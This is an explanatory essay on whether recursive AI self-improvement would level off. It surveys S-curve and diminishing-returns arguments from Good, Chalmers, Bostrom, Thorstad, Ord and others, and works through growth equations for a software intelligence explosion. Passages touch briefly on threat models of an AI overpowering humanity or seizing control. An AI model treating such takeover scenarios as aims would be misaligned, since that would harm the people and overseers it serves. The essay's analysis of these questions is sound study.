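# Would Superintelligence Limit Itself? Diminishing Returns and the S-Curve of Intelligence

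## What it would mean for intelligence to level off

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up progress by doing the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* that this process continues only if each machine can build one more intelligent than any its maker could have built. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. The expected result is superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

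According to the S-curve objection, the self-improvement loop may start but would not run away. Feedback loops are common and usually run down. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in research on a better process. The new process is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than sixteen years to recover its money and has nothing to fund an accelerating cycle. Teachers train other teachers, and better chips run the software that designs chips, yet neither loop has exploded. On this view, AI progress would look explosive for a while and then flatten.

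### The shape of the curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises in proportion to its own size. Write A for the quantity, t for time and k for a constant growth rate, and the rule is dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt stands for the speed at which A is rising. A quantity that obeys this rule doubles again and again in the same length of time. The logistic equation, the simplest description of an S-curve, adds a brake:

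dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling, the level that A approaches but never passes. While A is small next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay named after another term for S-curves, uses the total number of cases in an epidemic as its example. Suppose a disease spreads through a town of a million people, each of whom can catch it once, with k equal to 0.2 per day. At 1,000 cases, the bracket, which is the share of people who haven't yet caught the disease, is 0.999. About 200 people fall ill that day, and the total is doubling every three and a half days. At 500,000 cases, the bracket has dropped to one half and new cases peak at 50,000 a day. This is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, and on a logistic curve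 it always comes at half the ceiling. By 990,000 cases, fewer than 2,000 people fall ill each day because nearly everyone has already had the disease.

In this equation, K sets the height of the plateau and k sets the pace of growth. The two are independent, so a fast or slow pace doesn't determine how high the plateau will be. For AI, this leaves three separate questions: whether growth flattens, at what height, and how fast it gets there. The early part of the curve is little help in predicting the height, since the first thousand cases of a disease look much the same in a town of one million as in a country of a hundred million. AI also doesn't have to follow this particular equation. Its growth could be faster than exponential for a time and still slow down later.

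### Four claims under one name

"Diminishing returns" can mean at least four things in this debate, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

Levelling off often means that more computing power or more research adds less and less capability. *exponential ai takeoff is a myth*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of research on sorting algorithms, where the largest gains came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, though programmers were still finding slight improvements in 2002. Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. Suppose capability equals the base-10 logarithm of computing power. A million units of computing then give a capability of 6, ten million give 7 and a hundred million give 8. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last, but enough computing power could reach any score. *intelligence scales as the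 logarithm of compute and data* takes roughly this view of intelligence, and concludes that an IQ of 3000 may lie beyond even a civilisation that used the whole output of its star. That limit comes from the star's finite output, since the logarithm has no maximum.

A different claim is that each gain in capability brings less success in the world than the last. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy, computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without changing the nature of human existence. People value health and happiness more than computation, and turning computation into health and happiness gets harder with each doubling. An AI could therefore keep growing more capable while its power to cure diseases or win wars levelled off. The reverse is also possible, if a task yields nothing until a system reaches some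 threshold of ability, and a great deal after that.

The self-improvement loop might also weaken. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence lets a system build a successor only 5% better, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. These gains compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of an explosion, describes a "fizzle" that uses the same logarithm as above. An AI puts w units of thinking into improving itself and gets back log(w). It adds this gain to its effort and tries again, which returns log(w + log(w)), and so on. With 1,000 units to start and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 and the second 6.915. The third improves on the second by less than a hundred-thousandth. The loop stalls because the AI has only its own gains to add. It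 would still improve, slowly, if people kept supplying it with more chips.

Last, intelligence might have an absolute ceiling, a level that no amount of computing or research, and no number of further AI generations, could exceed. Such a ceiling is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because self-improvement could accelerate for years and carry AI far beyond human ability before reaching it.

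Whether a curve flattens also depends on what the vertical axis measures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale based on the odds of winning, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Ceilings also depend on the scale. The share of questions a system answers correctly cannot exceed 100%, but its average time between mistakes grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. A test score may level off near the top only because the test lacks questions hard enough to tell systems apart.

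### Where growth might stop

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion could run out:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.
- Intelligence per unit of resource has limits. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to the others would be slow, so a mind that needed a galaxy's resources would be a long time coming.
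- The hardware paradigm may give out, since the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm may give out in the same way, if the best possible neural network makes poor use of the computing power it runs on.
- Training data may run short. Many fields have left few records, above all where the knowledge depends on context or resists being put into words.
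- Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before it meets any of the other limits.

These obstacles are very different. A new kind of chip or learning algorithm could get past the limits of silicon and neural networks, but no invention would let a reasoner know the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Ord concludes from this variety that an intelligence explosion might stop well short of something like perfect rationality, which writers on the subject sometimes assume it would reach, and that two explosions that began from different systems might stop at different levels. He also considers limits on the speed of growth, which would slow the rise in intelligence without capping it.

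Researchers generally agree that intelligence has some ceiling. Ord, who writes about the most explosive growth anyone has modelled, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally go to infinity. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but he sees little reason to think human thought is close to those limits and finds it unlikely that evolution happened to get near them just recently.

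So the dispute is over how far the ceiling is above human ability. If human ability is 1 on the logistic curve and the ceiling, K, is 2, AI reaches human level at the inflection point. Its growth then slows as it approaches twice human ability, which it never quite reaches. If K is 1,000, the ceiling has reduced the growth rate by only 0.1 percent when AI reaches human level, and growth keeps accelerating until AI reaches 500 times human ability. There is no agreed unit for such multiples, so these figures are only illustrative. But both curves are S-curves, so proving that AI progress must follow an S-curve would not show which of these two futures to expect.

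*exponential ai takeoff is a myth* concedes that a limit reached only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to help anyone. Its argument depends on there being a much lower limit.

### What people use the argument for

S-curve arguments are directed at what Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the superintelligence perspective. Its adherents hold that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that the world will then change far faster than it did after electricity or the internet. Williams notes that each of these claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can therefore accept the direction and still use an S-curve argument to dispute the speed and scale.

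The most ambitious version of the argument concludes that AI is safe by nature, or at least much safer. *exponential ai takeoff is a myth* argues that any one of five constraints is enough to end exponential growth: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific discovery, and the unpredictability of the world. According to the post, these constraints will take hold within a factor of ten of present human knowledge. AI's upper limit would then be something like an extremely intelligent person who knew everything humans know. Progress would slow near that limit, which would give societies time to change their laws and regulate the technology. Lesser systems would still cause harm, for example through engineered pathogens and media manipulation, but the post more or less rules out an AI that overpowers humanity overnight.

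The post's argument is weakest on how high the ceiling is. One binding constraint does show that growth cannot stay exponential forever, but placing the ceiling near human level takes a further argument. The post argues mainly that data is the limit, because an AI that learns from what people have written will not get far past it, and testing new ideas in the real world is slow. Later progress in mathematics counts against this. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the autumn of 2026. The post does allow that AI can teach itself in domains like chess, where a computer can generate and check its own practice, and mathematics may be another such domain,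 but the example still shows that the written record does not limit AI in every domain.

Some proponents also argue that a plateau would lead to competition. As the leading AI neared the plateau, its gains would shrink and its rivals would catch up, leaving many systems of similar ability. None could seize control alone, and each would have to trade with the others and perhaps with people. This assumes that the rivals catch up before the leader has used its advantage, so the argument depends on how soon they do so as well as on how high the plateau is. Whether these systems would treat people well is a separate question.

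Others use the argument against the case for existential risk, without claiming to know where the ceiling is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that this case rests on the intelligence explosion, and that sixty years after Good described it, no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction. The objection has lost some force because AI now contributes to AI development. Smith cites a November 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. People still direct that research, so the paper's narrow claim may survive.

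Many current sceptics draw a more modest conclusion. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but that this will not make them dramatically different in nature. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the parts of research that are hardest to specify as tasks, which would slow progress but also let them stay in control. Because this safeguard depends on people remaining in the process, he considers a fully closed self-improvement loop a better target for regulation than computing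 power.

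## The philosophical case for diminishing returns, and the replies

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines than people can would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. His reasoning supports only the weaker claim that each machine would be more intelligent than its maker by some unspecified amount. A successor might be better by a tenth or by a millionth, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to little if they keep shrinking.

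Chalmers closes the gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. He writes δ (delta) for the amount by which the first machine above human level exceeds its maker. If the thesis holds, each machine can build one that is at least δ more intelligent than itself. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that the steps multiply, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, forty-nine steps are enough to get from human level to that multiple.

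Chalmers restricts the thesis to one class of systems and to about a hundred steps, provided those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. A ceiling beyond the last step would not affect his argument.

In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher in a Berkeley audience put to him. In the parody, a superteacher is better at teaching than anyone alive. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suspects that it fails because proportionality fails, since a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Unlike a teacher, an AI designer can enlarge or rebuild the mind it is trying to improve. This is a reason to expect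 AI to get further than teaching, but it doesn't show that the gains would stay proportional.

Chalmers offers little evidence that gains would stay proportionate. His example is that a small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to have been the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that one example from the birth of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, can't show that gains stay proportionate through a long process of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence.

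Chalmers had partly anticipated both objections. His argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, and programming might be one. An explosion in programming ability would then also raise any abilities correlated with it, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. He doesn't expect a single method to sustain a long run of improvement. Refining one design is like climbing a hill, which ends at the summit, but a more intelligent system might leap to a higher hill, though he has no knockdown argument that it would. He thinks the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

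### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same issue as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Optimization power, O, is the amount of effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance, R, is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If I is intelligence, then

dI/dt = O/R

An AI that works on itself adds to O as it improves. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which R is proportional to 1/I, so it falls as intelligence rises. Growth is then hyperbolic, which means that intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and would be infinite at 18 months.

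To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom appeals to Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, with help from better software, while human effort stays constant. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so each unit takes less effort. In the 2022 draft of his paper, Thorstad rejects both suppositions. He argues that doubling the transistors does not double the intelligence, and that chipmakers sustained the doublings only by doing far more research.

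Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the opposite assumption, that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence because a system picks the easy improvements first and has to search longer for the rest. If R rises in proportion to I, it cancels the rise in O, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. An AI that starts at an intelligence of 1 and initially improves by one unit a year would reach 100 in less than five years if recalcitrance stayed constant, but would take 99 years if recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence.

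Benthall says this is a reason to take recalcitrance seriously but is not decisive against an explosion. It doesn't imply a plateau either. Linear growth eventually passes every level, and if recalcitrance rises more steeply, each level just takes longer to reach. As long as someone keeps working on the problem, intelligence stops at a ceiling only if recalcitrance becomes infinite there.

He does argue that it becomes infinite for some parts of prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. His model is an agent that follows Bayes' rule: it begins with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Such an agent has four ways to improve:

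- It can calculate more accurately, but no system can do better than perfect accuracy.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the maximum speed of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior. By definition, though, the prior is whatever the agent believes before it learns from data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
- It can get better data, which has no known limit but has to come from the outside world.

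Benthall concludes that an AI can't produce an explosion by rewriting its own code. The argument is sound for an AI with fixed hardware and no new observations, but real developers buy chips and run experiments. The argument also includes no estimate of how far today's systems are from perfect accuracy or top speed, and an AI could improve enormously before reaching those limits.

### How quickly the gains shrink

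The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects AI to surpass people but doubts that it will run away. An AI might improve itself infinitely many times, he argues, and still face a bound on its total improvement. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, intelligence never more than doubles:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already raised this objection against Chalmers, who replied that his argument stipulates steps of at least δ, so they can't shrink towards zero. That stipulation makes the argument valid, but the dispute is about whether real AI systems can keep taking steps of that size.

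Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh with the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

Here the gains also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, as the logarithm does. Yampolskiy adds that an AI's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, in which case returns would not diminish.

Only measurements of successive AI systems could show which of the two series is closer to the truth. In Walsh's series each gain is half the last, while in the harmonic series the gains shrink by a smaller and smaller proportion, so that the hundredth term is 99% of the ninety-ninth. Even with those measurements, the more important question might be how much improvement arrives in a useful length of time. The harmonic series takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting level, which is about a thousand years at one generation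 a month.

A third series also starts at 1 with a first gain of one half, but each later gain is 99% of the one before. Its ceiling is 51 times the starting level. After a hundred generations it has reached about 33, while the harmonic series, which has no ceiling, has reached about 5. The height of Walsh's ceiling likewise depends on the size of the first gain and the rate at which later gains shrink, and he chose both numbers for illustration.

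Generation time matters as well. Chalmers describes a loop in which every new machine is twice as fast as its maker, so the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If nothing interrupted the process, infinitely many generations would fit into those four years, enough for even a harmonic series of gains to exceed any level. Chalmers accepts that physics would interrupt it. Unlike halving the gains, which caps intelligence, halving the generation times caps only the total time.

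Walsh puts more weight on a different objection, that being good at a task is not the same as being good at improving one's ability to do it. His example, from 2016, was that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replies that a system better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research, though he concedes that this is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. His reply is true of superintelligence by definition, but it doesn't explain how AI would reach that level. Walsh's example is now out of date, since AI systems contribute to AI research, and the current dispute is over how much they contribute.

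### The complexity brake and Chollet's essay

Gains could also shrink because the subject gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called this the complexity brake in a 2011 article that Walsh quotes. As scientists study a natural system such as the mind more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress towards understanding cognition slows.

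This is a problem for AI only if building greater intelligence requires understanding it. Chalmers, answering a different critic, points out that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce capable systems without a complete theory of the mind, by a route unlike that of human intelligence. Part of the slowdown may also be specific to humans, who can each master only so much specialised knowledge. Thorstad grants that AI is good at managing large stocks of knowledge, but maintains that good ideas would still run out. Similarly, people who fish a pond without restocking it catch the easy fish first, and even a better angler is then left with fish that are harder to catch.

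François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. He argued that no intelligence is truly general, because every mind is specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and that people owe much of their ability to the civilisation around them. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve less than the explosion argument assumes. He also described science as a system that already improves itself, yet advances at a roughly steady pace while using exponentially more resources.

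Yudkowsky responded the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all logically possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world contains only a small, orderly subset of those problems, and one method can beat another across nearly all of that subset. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI that outdoes people at everything they care about.

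Chollet's comparison with science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky had already addressed that kind of evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the key issue as the returns on reinvested cognition, or how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. Human science is a poor test of this because scientists reinvest in instruments and institutions while their brains stay the same. If the engineers behind Moore's law had been running on their own chips, each doubling would presumably have taken them less time. So the record of science doesn't show what happens when researchers improve their own minds. This weakens Chollet's evidence, but it doesn't show that such improvements would bring large returns. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in and state which curves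 history has already ruled out.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach human level. He rejects what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require rapid growth to continue through many doublings, and he thinks the hypothesis's defenders have not given good reasons to expect that.

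Thorstad compares AI with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion. He concludes that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown, including bottlenecks. If engineers can eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster. Such bottlenecks constrain the pace of self-improvement, although AI research at ten times its present speed would still be a drastic change. A slower process can also eventually reach the same level of intelligence as a faster one.

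Thorstad also argues that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites chess ratings, which have risen only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. But chess ratings use the logarithmic scale that Ord discusses, so the same record can count as exponential growth. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. Until both sides accept one, growth rates in "intelligence" are weak evidence for either side.

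Commenting on a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, one reader asked why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst of acceleration would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. But the number of doublings matters more than the number of days, since ten doublings in a week would multiply intelligence a thousandfold.

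Another commenter accepted that each doubling of intelligence may be harder than the last but denied that progress must then slow down. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, while the AI doing the research becomes twice as productive. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If each doubling takes three times as much research instead, it takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows but doesn't stop. Good ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown. The commenter also doubted that the hypothesis is extraordinary, because the world economy's growth has itself accelerated over the long run.

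*Rebooting the singularity* presents a paper that its author wrote with Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, in reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. The paper separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which has better arguments behind it and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad leaves room for something like the weak version when he allows that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strongest against the prospect of AI thousands of times more intelligent than people, and much weaker against AI that is merely well ahead of them.

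Readers of *rebooting the singularity* also argued about what an AI company would gain by copying an automated researcher. One critic thought that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good. The co-author replied with the example of duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain in different subjects, while a company that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". Both positions are plausible, and only an experiment could show how many copies would be too many.

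None of these sceptics shows at what level intelligence must stop increasing. Thorstad says his reasons for doubt don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. Walsh believes intelligence may have limits. He sees no reason to think people are close to them, but also little reason to think they are far above us. Chalmers doubts that evolution has come close to the limits, and argues that even if it had, speed and numbers could make AI far more capable than any person. His example is a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Walsh answers arguments from speed by saying that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess, although Chalmers's being would start with the intelligence of a genius.

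Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish, and we can't determine that rate just by reasoning about the word "intelligence". The claim that AI must level off near human ability is too strong for the same reason.

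## Growth equations for self-improving AI

Equations can't reveal how quickly the returns to AI research diminish, but they do show what kind of growth follows from any given rate. Most models of recursive self-improvement start from one rule:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the AI's capability and, as in the logistic equation, k sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, describes how strongly present capability feeds further growth. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the exponent determines the rest:

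| Growth exponent p | Second doubling | First ten doublings | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 75 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 11 months | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

Ten doublings multiply A about a thousandfold. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential, though it may still speed up in absolute terms. At p = 0.5, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and mathematicians call the time when A would become infinite a singularity.

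An exponent above 1 can come from ordinary-looking assumptions. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Moravec (1999), assumes that computers produce the world's new knowledge. If total computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. The exponent p is then 2, and the model has a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, which moves further into the future as p falls towards 1.

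*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) surveys many such models and finds that explosive growth is a typical outcome, because even slightly increasing returns produce it. Another model that explodes is therefore only weak evidence that real growth would. In Sandberg's view, the important question is whether a model that closely matches reality can produce explosive growth.

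Ord compares the infinities in these models to the singularities in physics, which show where a theory stops applying. When p is above 1, the models produce a hyperbolic curve. Such a curve might fit AI progress for only a few years and still be the best description of an enormous rise in capability, if most of that rise happened in those years.

### From researchers to an exponent

To connect p to something measurable, modellers have borrowed an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Technology therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and that depends on how many people are looking for them. In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

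dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ (delta) for how productive each of them is. The other two symbols describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures what economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ, or about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

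The exponent β (beta) measures fishing out, the tendency for each further percentage gain to take more work because researchers find the easy ideas first. If A doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. Jones gives the example of computer chips. Their density grew steadily for decades only because companies increased their research effort, and each doubling eventually took 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s.

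With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explains the steady growth of rich economies by the growth of their research workforce. If the workforce grows by n percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β percent a year. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.8 and a workforce that grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 3% a year. This growth would slow if the workforce stopped growing.

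AI could remove the dependence on population. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power that a company devotes to AI research. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C is constant and the equation has the same form as the one at the start of this section, with

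p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows research by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches its singularity in a little under eight years. If β is 0.8 instead, p is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and a thousandfold gain takes about twenty years. Researchers who try to measure this balance usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, r, which is above 1 exactly when p is.

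This version of the model describes a software intelligence explosion after AI has taken over all of the research. Ord points out that, strictly, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers would presumably also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has yet modelled those gains in intelligence convincingly, so the best-developed equations in this field describe a vast number of AI researchers but leave out the superintelligence under debate.

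Adding chips and money to the model makes explosive growth easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors that improve one another's technology, in an economy that spends part of its higher output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. Explosive growth in this model therefore requires little automation outside software, but the result still depends on the assumption that the equation holds when the research workforce is many times larger than any in history.

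### Whether a million researchers can work at once

In the standard equation, the exponent λ on research labor L stays the same however large L becomes, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to think of improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need a million different useful things to do.

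In Trammell's model, research is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for putting them to work in parallel, such as tools that let teams of AI agents divide up a project. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

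Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share their code and results without years of training. The argument is about whether past data can show that an explosion will happen, and when. Data from human research teams can't show this, because those teams have never grown as fast as an AI workforce could. One test would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and record the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

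The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff suspected that the effect went in the opposite direction. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he argues that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science. Human scientists communicate through speech and writing, which carry little information, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to all the information in the others. That would put λ above 1, at least for a while. The argument applies more clearly to a single large mind than to many separate copies, and current AI systems are mostly separate copies.

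### Slowing down without levelling off

No value of β, however large, produces an S-curve. The growth rate kA^p is greater than zero at every level of A, even when p is negative, so capability keeps rising and eventually passes any given level. Ord's table of growth rates includes p = −999, for which A grows roughly as the thousandth root of time. Each doubling then takes 2^1000 times as long as the one before, so no civilisation could wait for the second, although A still has no upper limit.

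Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can thus change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown, but it can't show that growth will stop at some level, because models of this form never level off, whatever the value of β. The lack of a plateau in these models isn't evidence against a ceiling either, because choosing a power law rules out a plateau before any data are considered. Ord calls the endless growth a by-product of a simple equation and notes that more flexible equations can easily level off.

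Sandberg finds that published economic growth models also tend to use equations chosen to avoid explosions. In one case, economists decided in advance that knowledge must never become infinite in a finite time and must never have started from zero at a definite date. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level, only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful for a limited period even if it doesn't hold for all time.

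To get a plateau, the modeller has to subtract a damping term:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

The function f(A) is the growth that the feedback loop would produce on its own, and g(A) is the drag on it. At first g is close to zero. It then rises faster than f, and capability levels off where the two are equal. In the logistic equation, f is kA and g is kA²/K, which puts the plateau at K. For growth that starts out faster than exponential, Ord suggests an equation of the same kind:

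dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Capability now levels off where f(A) equals K, so K is no longer the ceiling on capability. In an example with p = 2, A starts at 1, k is chosen so that A would become infinite after ten years without a ceiling, and K is set so that the ceiling is 100. A reaches 10 after 9.0 years and 50 after 9.9 years, almost exactly as it would with no ceiling. It passes its inflection point at 71 and reaches 99 after 10.2 years.

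An ordinary logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, while this one keeps accelerating until it is about 70% of the way to its ceiling. It then takes less than three months to come within 1% of the ceiling. If AI progress followed such a curve, the sceptics would be right that it is an S-curve, but anyone who waited for growth to slow before acting would have almost no time left.

Ord considers two sources of damping. A system might run out of room for improvement as it approached the best possible design, or its size and complexity might stall its progress long before that. Sandberg adds that there may be only a finite number of useful facts about nature, so discoveries become rarer as fewer remain. Physical limits on computing could have a similar effect. Any of these would justify a damping term, but the equation does not determine the value of K.

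### Why the length of the loop matters

Growth can also stay faster than exponential forever without reaching a singularity. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), a small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed to reach infinite capability. There is a singularity if and only if this total is finite.

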